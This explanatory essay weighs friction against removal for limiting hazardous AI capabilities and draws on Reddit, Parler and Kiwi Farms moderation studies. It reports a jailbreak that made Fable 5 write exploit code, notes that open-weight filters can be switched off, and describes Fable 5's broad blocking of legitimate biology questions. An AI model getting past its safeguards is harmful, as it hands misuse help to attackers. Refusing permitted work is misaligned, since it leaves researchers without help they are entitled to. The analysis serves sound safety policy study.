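# Friction versus removal as ways to limit access to hazardous AI capabilities

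## What friction and removal mean, and how their effects are measured

Friction and removal are two ways of limiting access to something hazardous. Friction is any measure that leaves the thing available but makes it harder to find, or slower, riskier or more expensive to get. Removal takes away the thing itself, such as a site, an account, a file, an AI model or one of the model's capabilities. Both are older than AI. Police patrol some drug markets more heavily and close others, and social media companies make some posts harder to find and delete others. AI companies now use both because a model that can debug software or interpret a blood test may also help someone write malware or work on a pathogen.

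Friction and removal may deter different people. Some people give up at the first obstacle, while others try another site or method. How much a restriction reduces harm depends on which group causes most of it and what that group does once blocked.

### Degrees of friction

In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz ranks activities on a scale from those that happen by default, through those that are legal but annoying, to those that are physically impossible. He argues that small barriers change behaviour far more than their size suggests. His main example is American sports betting, where participation rose sharply once phone apps made betting easy. The essay offers examples but no measurements. Its principle that relative friction is what counts matters a good deal for AI. People choose among options, so a barrier works to the extent that it makes one option harder than the next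 best one.

Visibility reduction is friction that hides something from search, recommendations or feeds without deleting it. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (2025) gives the example of Facebook moving posts with sensational health claims down the feed, and notes that users hardly notice such measures. *I Won the Election!* (2021), a study of Twitter, makes the same distinction between friction and removal, using "hard" moderation for the deletion of posts, users or communities and "soft" moderation for warning labels, hidden posts and limits on sharing. Deplatforming is the removal of a person, community or site by the company that hosts or serves it, though some papers, including *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025), use the word only for the permanent removal of whole communities.

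Hiding offensive content can reduce how much of it people see without reducing how much they write. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomized trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second trial, software scored each new post for toxicity, and the site kept high-scoring posts out of half the users' feeds. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but they visited, read and wrote as much as before and wrote no fewer offensive posts themselves. However, the trial assigned the filter to readers, so it provides little evidence about whether authors would stop if nobody saw their posts. An earlier Facebook study that Grüning and Katsaros describe addresses that question more directly. Deleting a comment made its author less likely to post similar ones, while hiding it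 had no significant effect. Only the deletions came with a notice to the author, which may explain the difference.

### Where the AI measures fall

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that a provider puts around an AI model. Together with fees and the decisions a developer takes before release, they fall on the scale roughly like this:

| Measure | How it works | Friction or removal |
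|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Friction, if rewording or another model yields the same output |
| Filter | Separate software blocks a request or an answer | Friction, on the same condition |
| Paywall | The user must pay for access | Friction |
| Identity check | The user must prove who they are | Friction for those who can pass it, close to removal for the rest |
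| Account ban | The provider closes the account | Removal of the account, but only friction for someone who can open another |
| Withheld model | The developer keeps the model from the public | Removal |
| Filtered training data | The developer deletes hazardous material before training | Removal of the capability, as far as it succeeds |

Providers combine these methods. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that trains its model to refuse, filters both requests and answers, and suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests. The company also checks identities to make it hard for banned users to return under a new name. Otherwise, they would need little more than a new email address. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes using an identity check to give security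 researchers access to sensitive abilities. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants must show government ID, and since September 2026 individual members have also needed a physical security key. Those without one return to the ordinary level of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mixture of friction and removal, in which the company offers the same underlying model to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos.

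Whether a refusal is removal depends on what else the person can use, even though any refusal looks like removal to the person who gets no answer. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of an earlier version, Fable 5, and had it write code that exploited a software flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in making the incident look minor, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other available models. If Fable 5 had refused, the person asking would have lost only the few minutes it takes to open another model. The company has since proposed grading jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get past safeguards) partly by "capability gain", which is how much they let a user do beyond what available tools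 already allow.

Researchers measure something close to this as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as web search. When uplift is near zero, a refusal withholds almost nothing. When uplift is large and no other model offers the same help, a refusal comes close to removal, except that a jailbreak can still get past it. The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot withdraw it once it is released. Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey from the time of GPT-4, that users of such models can often switch off the filters by changing a few lines of code.

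Clymer and colleagues turn the idea of friction into a formula. They express the yearly risk from one kind of misuse as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time that misusers will invest, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards enter through *p*. Suppose a misuser needs *r* answers and could get *Q* of them a day from an unguarded model. That takes *r/Q* days. With safeguards the same person also spends *E(r)* days evading them, and so reaches the same chance of success only after *r/Q + E(r)* days. Anyone whose patience runs out sooner is less likely to succeed. To estimate *E(r)*, the developer pays a red team, people hired to attack the safeguards, and records how long they take.

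The authors call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Two of its simplifications bear directly on deterrence. It fixes the number of attempts, so it doesn't account for people whom the safeguards discourage from starting, and it assumes that a blocked user keeps working on the same model instead of switching to a rival's. It also measures uplift relative to a world without the assistant, whereas many experiments compare AI with web search.

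### Determination and skill

A casual user, whom criminologists would call opportunistic, acts because it is easy and makes little effort when blocked. A determined user keeps looking for another way. A skilled user is someone who could do the harmful task, or most of it, without the restricted tool. Talk of "sophisticated actors" tends to merge determination with skill, but they vary separately, as these invented cases illustrate:

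| | Unskilled | Skilled |
|---|---|---|
| **Casual** | A pupil follows a link to an app that undresses people in photographs, finds it dead and forgets about it | A professional retoucher could make the same fake by hand, but would do it only if it took seconds |
| **Determined** | A man with no training in biology spends months trying to coax a chatbot into helping him grow a pathogen | A malware author writes his own code, uses a chatbot to work faster and changes chatbots when one refuses |

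In criminology, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for American police, treats an offender's motivation and their familiarity with other places, targets and techniques as separate predictors of what happens after a crackdown. For AI, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes technical sophistication one of six attributes of a misuser. The lowest tier of sophistication covers people who type prompts into someone else's interface. The next covers people who run their own model and can easily sidestep a refusal on a company's website.

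Restrictions help most against people who are determined but unskilled, because the tool supplies something they lack. Clymer and colleagues built their model around this group. They define a "novice" as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Restrictions slow the malware author without removing the ability, and they stop the retoucher, who could do the harm without the tool. Any of these positions can change over time. The policing guide notes that highly motivated offenders may learn new skills when their usual methods fail, which opportunists rarely bother to do, so a barrier that holds for a month may not hold for a year.

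### The argument for restricting capabilities, and its cost

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) set out when it makes sense to restrict what AI can do for people. They divide misuse into three stages, in which someone acquires a capability, uses it in a way that causes harm, and then faces a response. A developer can act at the first stage by building an image generator that will not draw nudes, a social network can act at the second by taking such images down, and a court can act at the third by punishing whoever made them.

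Other things being equal, they prefer to intervene at later links in the chain, because more information is available by then. A question about how to break into a network might come from a thief or from the people who defend the network, and a model cannot always distinguish them. A restriction at the first link therefore limits legitimate use as well, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Their summary for general readers, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, names three conditions that still favour early restriction: the harm is especially large, measures further along the chain are insufficient alone, and the restriction can be narrow.

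They also compare a restriction's benefits and harms by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio divides the total harm of the misuses by the total value of the legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio divides the share of misuses that a restriction catches by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, and adjusts for how strongly it affects each. (The paper's verbal definition inverts this second fraction, but the formula fits the argument.) If the product exceeds 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys. In an invented case where legitimate use is worth ten times the harm from misuse, a filter that catches 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses scores 0.1 × 40 = 4. A broader filter that catches 90% of misuses and 30% of legitimate uses scores 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so it does more harm than good even though it stops more misuse.

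Anthropic knowingly accepted a poor ratio of this kind. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and had a weaker model answer them, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the model's safeguards, but the blocks fell unevenly, since biologists met them constantly and a novelist might never have met one. By August 2026 the company had rewritten the filter and cut the diversions by about 85% in its tests, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 could not be used for professional drug research. OpenAI concedes a similar problem in cybersecurity, where a request to find flaws in code can serve repair or attack and past restrictions got in the way of good-faith work.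 Refusals may also deter casual legitimate users more than determined attackers, since a student may close the window when an attacker would reword the question.

Anderljung and Hazell weigh these drawbacks against an example involving toxins. Two researchers reversed one setting in a drug-discovery program, ran it for a few hours on a 2015 laptop and obtained a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell admit that restricting such programs would not stop someone who trained their own, but they think it is worthwhile to reduce the number of people able to do harm. This is the central argument for friction, and it is sound as long as harm is roughly proportional to the number of people able to cause it.

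### Displacement and the net effect

Displacement is the shift of blocked activity to another venue, tool or method. The net effect of a restriction is the change in total harmful activity after allowing for that shift. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, crime falls by 100 offences in the area the police target and rises by 50 in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. The guide lists five things an offender can change: the time, place, target, tactic and type of offence. A user who moves to a rival chatbot has changed place, and one who learns a jailbreak has changed tactic. Displacement can also lead people to commit milder or more serious offences. Sometimes crime also falls in places the police never targeted, because offenders overestimate how far the crackdown reaches. Criminologists call this opposite of displacement "diffusion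 of benefits".

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, and found that these measures do not simply move crime elsewhere (displacement). Their benefits can also spread beyond the original target (diffusion). The evaluations included 572 checks for one effect or the other, with displacement observed in 26% and diffusion in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime the measure achieved. Some displacement may have gone unnoticed, since offenders can move to places without data or to crimes that victims rarely report.

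It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. The figures are low partly because offenders stay close to what they know, and an unfamiliar district means effort and risk. According to the policing guide, a casual shoplifter probably would not travel to a distant supermarket because the local one had improved its security. A chatbot user, however, can switch to a second chatbot without travelling, and it works much like the first.

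For the same reason, a fall in abuse on one site does not show the net effect of a ban. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* argues that studies of bans tend to record the improvement on the platform that imposed them and overlook the platforms that banned users move to. Those users are hard to follow. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) looked for signs of migration from Reddit to Voat, a similar site with looser rules, but could not match accounts across the two, and Voat was only one of the places users might have gone.

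### Two ways of estimating an effect

Even on a single site, a fall after a ban may have other causes, such as users already losing interest or an election ending. To account for this, most studies of bans use one of two methods to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

The first is difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the group that faced the restriction and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that did not. In Grüning and Katsaros's first trial, Nextdoor's filter hid a comment only after another member had reported it. Members with the filter averaged 2.294 views of offensive comments before the trial and 2.070 after it, a fall of 0.224. Members without the filter went from 2.251 to 2.354, a rise of 0.103. The estimated effect is −0.224 − 0.103 = −0.327, or 0.327 fewer views per member, compared with 0.224 fewer in a simple before-and-after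 comparison. Members received the filter at random, so the groups were alike at the start. Studies of bans lack random assignment and rely on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Similar trends before the ban make this assumption more believable but cannot prove it.

When a company bans one large community, there may be no single similar community to compare it with. The synthetic control method combines several instead, for instance 50% of one forum, 30% of a second and 20% of a third. The researcher chooses the weights so that the mixture tracks the banned community as closely as possible before the ban, and treats any later gap between the two as the ban's effect. If no mixture fits the earlier period well, the later gap is weak evidence of an effect.

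Displacement can distort the results of both methods. Suppose, with invented figures, that two forums would each have fallen from 1,000 abusive posts a week to 900 without any restriction. Restricting one brings it down to 600, which is 300 fewer than it would have had. If 100 of those posts move to the other forum, that forum stays at 1,000, and the net reduction is 200. Difference-in-differences, with the second forum as the comparison, estimates a reduction of 400, because displacement raises the estimate while reducing the net effect.

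### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 would-be misusers, 900 are casual and 100 are determined. Friction stops 70% of the casual misusers and 5% of the determined ones, while removal stops 80% and 10%, respectively.

| | Friction | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users stopped, of 900 | 630 | 720 |
| Determined users stopped, of 100 | 5 | 10 |
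| Fall in harm if everyone does equal harm | 63.5% | 73.0% |
| Fall in harm if a determined user does 50 times as much | 14.9% | 20.7% |
| The same, if removal also makes the remaining determined users 20% more harmful | 14.9% | 5.4% |

Friction stops 635 of 1,000 people and removal stops 730, so if everyone would do equal harm, friction prevents 63.5% of the harm and removal 73%. If each of the 100 determined users would instead do 50 times the harm of a casual one, total harm without any restriction is 900 + 100 × 50 = 5,900 units, and determined users account for about 85% of it. Friction then prevents 630 + 5 × 50 = 880 units, about 15% of the total, and removal prevents 720 + 10 × 50 = 1,220 units, about 21%. Both measures prevent a much smaller share of the harm, even though they stop the same people as before.

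The last row adds displacement. It assumes that removal drives the remaining 90 determined users to an unmoderated venue, where they learn from one another and each becomes 20% more harmful. They now do 90 × 60 = 5,400 units of harm, and the 180 remaining casual users add 180. The total of 5,580 is only 5.4% below the starting point, although removal has cut the number of active misusers from 1,000 to 270. Friction leaves 365 of them active but results in less total harm, provided that it causes no such displacement itself. Removal becomes worse than friction once the remaining determined users become about 8% more harmful, and worse than no intervention beyond about 27%.

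## Reddit's quarantines and bans

Reddit has used friction and removal on the same communities, so it is a good place to compare them. The site consists of forums called subreddits, which users create and volunteers moderate. When a subreddit keeps breaking the site's rules, Reddit's staff can quarantine it, which is a form of friction, or ban it. A ban closes the forum but leaves its members' accounts open, so researchers can follow what they do elsewhere on Reddit.

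### What a quarantine changes

A quarantined subreddit stays online, but it disappears from Reddit's search results and recommendations and from the feeds of people who do not subscribe to it. Anyone who opens its address sees a warning of "shocking or highly offensive content" and must choose whether to continue. *Reddit quarantined* (Copland, 2020) notes that the subreddit also disappears from its own subscribers' feeds until they notice and put it back. A quarantine therefore hinders members as well as strangers, although members know what they are looking for.

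When Reddit relaunched quarantines in September 2018, it said it wanted to keep people from coming across quarantined material by accident and hoped that a public signal of disapproval would make subscribers reconsider their behaviour. On the same day it quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with more than 250,000 subscribers, and told the moderators that they could appeal once they had enforced better rules for at least a month.

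### Fewer newcomers, the same language

*Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies the quarantines of r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. r/The_Donald had more than 750,000 subscribers when Reddit quarantined it in June 2019 after repeated reports that members were inciting violence. The study covers the 180 days before and after each quarantine and includes over 85 million posts, about 75 million of them from comparison forums.

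To estimate what would have happened without the quarantine, the researchers extended each forum's earlier trend, a method called interrupted time series. In outline, they fitted

log N(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D(t)

where N(t) is the expected number of new users in the ten-day period t, b₁ is the existing trend, and D(t) is 0 before the quarantine and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b₂ then captures the sudden change when the quarantine began. For r/TheRedPill it was −1.58, and since e to the power −1.58 is about 0.21, only about a fifth of the expected newcomers arrived. The researchers ran the same regression on 100 comparison forums for each quarantined one, picking those where many of the same people posted.

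New users fell by 79.5% on r/TheRedPill and by 58% on r/The_Donald, and both drops were larger than chance variation among the comparison forums would explain. Total posts fell by 52% on r/TheRedPill but rose by just under 4% on r/The_Donald, an increase that was not unusual among similar forums. The researchers also counted misogynistic words on r/TheRedPill and racist words on r/The_Donald, and found no change in the rate of either. They conclude that established members carried on as before, though they measured each forum as a whole and did not follow individuals.

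These percentages may overstate how much the quarantines reduced the number of newcomers, because that number also fell in the comparison forums, by an average of 32% in one set and 41% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the quarantines also dampened activity in related communities. But something else could have caused a decline across all these forums, in which case the quarantine's own effect on r/The_Donald would be a drop of roughly 30 to 40%.

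Copland compared the two months before and after the September 2018 quarantines of r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels, a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Posting fell by about half on both. The share of posts with misogynistic terms barely changed, from 24.8% to 25.6% on r/TheRedPill and from 27.6% to 28.0% on r/Braincels. With fewer posts overall, the number containing such terms fell from about 121,000 to 64,000 across the two forums. The study had no comparison forums, and more than half of the matches on r/Braincels came from a category that includes in-group slang such as "incel" and "cope". Even so, its figures for r/TheRedPill agree closely with those of Chandrasekharan and colleagues.

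### Who stopped arriving

These results suggest that friction deters recruits but has little effect on existing members. That conclusion depends partly on who counts as a recruit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues define a new user as anyone who posts in the forum for the first time since their data began, after a 30-day buffer. This definition excludes people who only read, who may well outnumber those who post. It includes people who come to argue and some old members returning after a long break, although the typical gap between a user's posts was only eight days.

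Many of the newcomers deterred by quarantine may not have shared the forum's politics. *A Tale of Two Subreddits* (Shen and Rosé, 2022) examined the quarantines of r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a forum for fans of a left-wing podcast, comparing the 50 days before and after each one. It labelled users as left, right or neutral according to the other forums where their posts were well received. On both forums, newcomers who did not share the forum's politics became much rarer. Among newcomers who did share it, the estimated change was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so some loss of sympathetic recruits remains possible. Shen and Rosé's analysis of users included only people with at least ten comments in a forum, whereas Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted anyone who posted once. The larger falls in the earlier study may therefore include many people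 who would have commented once and left.

On this evidence, a quarantine mainly keeps out casual visitors, including critics. Someone who already agrees with r/The_Donald has a reason to look for it and can still reach it by typing the address. The loss of critics is also a drawback, since Shen and Rosé found that the average user of either forum had less contact with political opponents after the quarantine. Some members of r/Braincels welcomed this, including one who wrote, "no more normies. i love it."

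It is harder to establish whether people who never joined went elsewhere, because someone who never posts leaves nothing to trace. The closest available measure is the number of newcomers to related subreddits, and the two studies disagree on this even for r/The_Donald. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found fewer newcomers in most of the related forums, while Shen and Rosé found more overall and concluded that people were trying alternatives. A short burst of searching that faded within weeks would fit both results, because one study covers 50 days after the quarantine and the other 180. Neither study tested this explanation or counted newcomers on other websites. They also can't separate the effect of the warning page from the effect of removing the subreddit from search results and feeds, which matters to anyone who wants to copy only one of these measures.

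### What members did

Some existing members also became less active. Activity on r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels fell by half, more than a loss of newcomers alone could explain, and Shen and Rosé found a clear drop in posting on r/ChapoTrapHouse, including among users who shared its politics.

Some of r/TheRedPill's members may have moved to a site that its moderators already ran without outside oversight. According to Copland, eleven days after the quarantine the moderators set up an automatic comment, pinned to the top of every discussion, that directed readers to that site and encouraged them to keep the same usernames. Chandrasekharan and colleagues looked for pinned posts asking members to leave and found none, but their search would have missed a pinned comment. Copland could not count how many people followed the link, so the fall of about half in r/TheRedPill's activity is an upper limit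 on what the quarantine achieved there.

On r/The_Donald, the most committed members appear to have reduced their commenting more than the rest after the quarantine. Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, identified 2,239 core users who had posted there at least once a week for the 30 weeks before the quarantine. They were about 1% of the people who posted there but wrote about 29% of the comments in the 60 weeks around the quarantine. In the 30 weeks after it, they wrote 27% fewer comments there than forecast from their earlier activity, compared with 10.7% fewer for all users. Subtracting the core users' figures from the totals suggests that everyone else's comments fell by only about 3%.

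Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers chose the group. People picked for posting every week can only become less regular, and the forecast had no comparison group to show how many would have drifted away anyway. The overall decline also seems to conflict with the flat activity that Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported. Timing probably explains this. Posting jumped for about two days as members discussed the quarantine, then fell over the following months, so a test for a sudden change at the start gives a different result from an average over 30 weeks.

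### r/The_Donald from quarantine to ban

Reddit went further on 26 February 2020, when it removed several of r/The_Donald's moderators and allowed only approved users to start new discussions. Anyone could still read and comment, but most members lost a basic capability, so this restriction was closer to removal than to friction. The forum was nearly inactive within weeks, so Reddit's ban on 29 June 2020 affected almost nobody.

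Trujillo and Cresci tracked what the core users did in other subreddits after the quarantine and again after the restriction. The figures in this table, except those for news links, compare actual behaviour with a forecast based on the months just before each intervention.

| Core users of r/The_Donald | After the quarantine | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in r/The_Donald | −27% | Ceased within weeks |
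| Comments in other subreddits | −18% | −7% (possibly no change) |
| New discussions started in other subreddits | −1% (no clear change) | −33% |
| Core users commenting in other subreddits on a given day | −15% | −21% |
| Severely toxic share of comments in other subreddits | −2% | +3% |
| News links in other subreddits from unreliable outlets (67% before the quarantine) | 72% | 75% |

Removal had the larger effect on activity. According to *One of Many* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2023), the core users wrote 3.32 million posts across Reddit in the 30 weeks before the quarantine, 2.51 million in the 30 weeks after it and 0.85 million in the 30 weeks after the restriction. Most of the second drop came from losing r/The_Donald itself, and these users did not make up for it elsewhere on Reddit. The daily averages in the 2022 paper imply that they wrote about 1.05 million posts in other subreddits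 after the quarantine and 0.85 million after the restriction.

The effects on content are smaller and harder to interpret. Inside r/The_Donald, the share of severely toxic comments by core users fell as soon as the quarantine began, then rose past its earlier level after about six months. In other subreddits, the share rose slightly after the restriction, even when Trujillo and Cresci excluded the weeks of the George Floyd protests. The growing share of links to unreliable outlets may be displacement within Reddit, since members who could no longer post them in r/The_Donald had to post them elsewhere or not at all.

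Many members left Reddit for a site of their own, thedonald.win. In November 2019, three months before the restriction, a moderator had asked them to bookmark it, so the quarantine had given the community time to prepare. A 2021 study of the move by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, summarised by Trujillo and Cresci, found that the new site had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the subreddit, but that former r/The_Donald users became more toxic and showed more signs of radicalisation. This resembles the invented example in which removal leaves fewer but more harmful users, though toxic language is a poor measure of harm.

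Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that looser moderation on the new site explained the rise in toxicity. Trujillo and Cresci doubt that this fully explains it, because they found a similar but slight rise among people who stayed on Reddit, under its usual rules. They think that isolation from the rest of Reddit may have pushed members towards more extreme positions. Their 2023 paper, which examines users individually, reports a slight overall fall in toxicity but extreme changes in some users.

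### The bans of June 2020

On the day Reddit banned r/The_Donald, it also banned about 2,000 other subreddits under a new rule against hateful content. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), economists at the University of Warwick, study what happened to the people who used them. Reddit never published the full list, but they identified 112 of the larger forums and found about 190,000 users who had commented in at least one of them between January and March 2020. They used difference-in-differences on nearly 1.9 billion comments from that year, with the rest of Reddit as the comparison group. They excluded everything written in the banned forums, so the results reflect a change in behaviour elsewhere and not simply the deletion of the worst forums.

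They also dealt with a problem that weakens the core-user figures for r/The_Donald: a group defined by its activity early in the year will shrink as people lose interest. They built a placebo group in the same way from users of similar forums that Reddit had not banned. They then estimated the bans' effect on activity as the change among users of banned forums minus the change in the placebo group.

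The affected users did not leave Reddit at a noticeably higher rate than others. The quarter who had spent the largest share of their time in banned forums wrote about 5% more comments in the rest of Reddit than they otherwise would have (the figure in the paper's introduction is 10%). The increase came from left-wing users, who wrote about 15% more, while right-wing users showed no change. Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that left-wing users had more substitutes. The increase lasted until the end of the year, so it was not just a brief protest.

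Affected users' use of slurs fell by 0.38 per 1,000 comments, about 10% of their average rate of 3.81. The paper reports a fall of about 20% because it divides by the average for all Reddit users in the sample, 1.86. The fall was nearly as large when the researchers compared people commenting under the same post, so users had not just moved to politer discussions. Word lists miss coded insults and hateful remarks without slurs, so hateful content as a whole could have fallen by less.

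The change took about ten weeks to level off. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think that users had been carrying habits from the banned forums into the rest of Reddit, and that these habits faded once users no longer spent time in those forums. They think fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, since Reddit had closed forums without penalising individuals. They also checked whether the old communities had regrouped. Former members replied to one another more often in the week after the ban, probably to discuss it, but after that no more often than before.

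These results are more favourable to removal than those from r/The_Donald. The evidence is also stronger in one respect, because it includes a comparison group, whereas Trujillo and Cresci had only a forecast. But this study counted slurs among 190,000 users of many forums, while Trujillo and Cresci scored the general toxicity of 2,239 of the most devoted members of a single forum. A ban could improve the average user's language while leaving a committed minority angrier.

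The Warwick paper has no data from other platforms, so it cannot show the net effect across the internet. It notes that Parler, a right-wing social network, had no significant rise in membership linked to the ban. The researchers know of one clear case of a community rebuilding itself elsewhere. Members of r/gendercritical, a forum hostile to transgender people, set up a site, which closed in 2025. A mass departure seems unlikely because the people who stayed on Reddit were at least as active as before, but some users may have taken their most hateful conversations to places the researchers could not see.

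### Leaving the movement

A blocked user can also give up the activity altogether, but activity counts normally show only that the user is gone. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) observed some of these exits in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* by studying r/exredpill, a support forum for people trying to leave the anti-feminist movements to which r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels belonged. They measured activity there for 120 days before and after Reddit acted against the movements' forums.

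Reddit's bans clearly increased activity on r/exredpill. After Reddit banned r/Braincels in October 2019, activity on r/exredpill was 88% higher than a forecast based partly on similar forums, and the number of newcomers was 174% higher. After it banned r/MGTOW, a forum for men who renounce relationships with women, in August 2021, activity was 65% above forecast and the number of newcomers 32% above. The newcomers do not seem to have come to make trouble. Two researchers read 200 of their comments and found that 94% neither attacked the forum nor supported the old ideas.

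The earlier quarantines of the same forums produced no reliable change in activity or in the number of newcomers. Arrivals from r/Braincels and r/TheRedPill rose by 25% after their quarantine in 2018, but the authors acknowledge that, with six such comparisons, a result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

The percentages look large because r/exredpill was small. The ban of r/Braincels brought it an estimated 46 additional former posters from that forum, and the ban of r/MGTOW brought 21. The data include about 50,000 users of r/Braincels and 123,000 of r/MGTOW, so these were fewer than one in a thousand users in each case. The true number who left is probably higher, because the count misses people who only read r/exredpill, opened a new account or quit without seeking support. Russo and colleagues suggest that a ban works where a quarantine does not because it breaks the ties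 between members, who otherwise keep talking mainly to one another.

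## The shutdown of Parler and the campaign against Kiwi Farms

After Reddit banned their forums, members could still use the rest of a large site with ordinary rules. Members of a standalone website have no such fallback when the companies that keep it online withdraw. Researchers have closely studied two such cases. Amazon took the right-wing network Parler offline in January 2021, and a series of technology companies tried to shut down the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in late 2022.

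### Parler goes offline

Parler grew quickly after the American presidential election of November 2020, when larger social networks began to remove more election misinformation. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Limits of Deplatforming* (2023), Parler had more than 15 million users at its peak in January 2021. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, Google and Apple found evidence that extremists had used Parler to plan it, and removed the app from their stores. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January, which also took its website down. Parler relaunched with another host on 25 February.

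Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, examined where Parler's users went in the meantime. (Horta Ribeiro also led the 2021 study of r/The_Donald's move to its own site.) They used two panels of Americans whom Nielsen, a market research company, pays to let it track what they do online. One panel covered 76,677 desktop users and the other 36,028 phone users. The researchers counted visits to Parler and to ten other "fringe" services with loose moderation, including Gab, Rumble, Telegram and 4chan.

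While Parler was offline, use of the other services rose so much that more people visited at least one fringe site each day than before the shutdown. The shutdown may have backfired, but the riot had also drawn attention to these sites, and some of the new visitors may never have used Parler.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis to isolate the shutdown's effect on Parler's own users. They compared 344 panel members who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 who had spent that long on other fringe sites but not on Parler, matching the groups on demographics and earlier activity. They then measured how each person's chance of visiting a site on a given day changed between December and the shutdown.

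| Estimated effect of the shutdown on daily visits | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

Someone who visited both Parler and Gab on the same day counts only once in the total, so the first two rows do not add up to the third. On this measure, displacement cancelled out the gain from removing Parler.

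The panels improve on the Reddit data because they track people from site to site and include those who read without posting. But they record visits, not content, so they cannot show whether people read or wrote anything more extreme than before. They also cover only the weeks of the shutdown, which were exceptionally tense. With 344 Parler users, the estimates are imprecise, and "no significant change" is consistent with a modest fall or rise.

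The figures for other fringe sites may also be too high. The researchers chose the comparison group because its members used those sites in December, and a group chosen this way tends to become less active anyway, as with r/The_Donald's core users. This objection applies less to the result for all fringe sites together, because everyone in both groups had recently used one.

### Which Parler users moved

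*Content Moderation at the Infrastructure Layer* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and Tucker, 2022) used data from individual phones and found that a large fraction of Parler's users did not move to an alternative platform. This can be reconciled with the Nielsen results, because an average increase of 10.9 percentage points could come from one user in nine starting to visit another fringe site every day while the other eight changed nothing.

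The people who did move were mostly heavy users who already consumed a lot of partisan media. Many fringe platforms briefly gained users, but the lasting migration was to Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels and little moderation. Former Parler users saw more misinformation and partisan content there than they had before. The Regulatory Review reports that exposure also rose among Telegram users who had never been on Parler. If the new arrivals caused that increase, the shutdown harmed people it did not target.

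Parler failed to win back its users after the relaunch. *Replatformization* (Van Schenck, 2024) reports that by February 2024 the site's address showed only a "coming soon" page. The shutdown therefore badly damaged Parler but did not measurably reduce its users' visits to similar sites, at least in the first weeks.

### The campaign against Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, founded in 2013, is a forum whose members mock and harass people. Many of the targets are transgender or autistic, and some have killed themselves. On 5 August 2022 a member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders and was planning more, which brought armed officers to her home. On 22 August she launched a Twitter campaign to make technology companies drop the forum.

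The campaign's main target was Cloudflare, which protected Kiwi Farms from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. A site with so many enemies could not easily stay up without that protection. Cloudflare at first refused to withdraw it, arguing that infrastructure companies should not police content without a court order and that withdrawal would only slow the forum down. On 3 September it withdrew protection anyway, citing an immediate threat to human life.

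*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reconstructs what followed. The three Cambridge researchers had already been collecting the forum's public posts, 10.1 million of them since 2013, and added Telegram messages, web traffic estimates and the campaigners' tweets.

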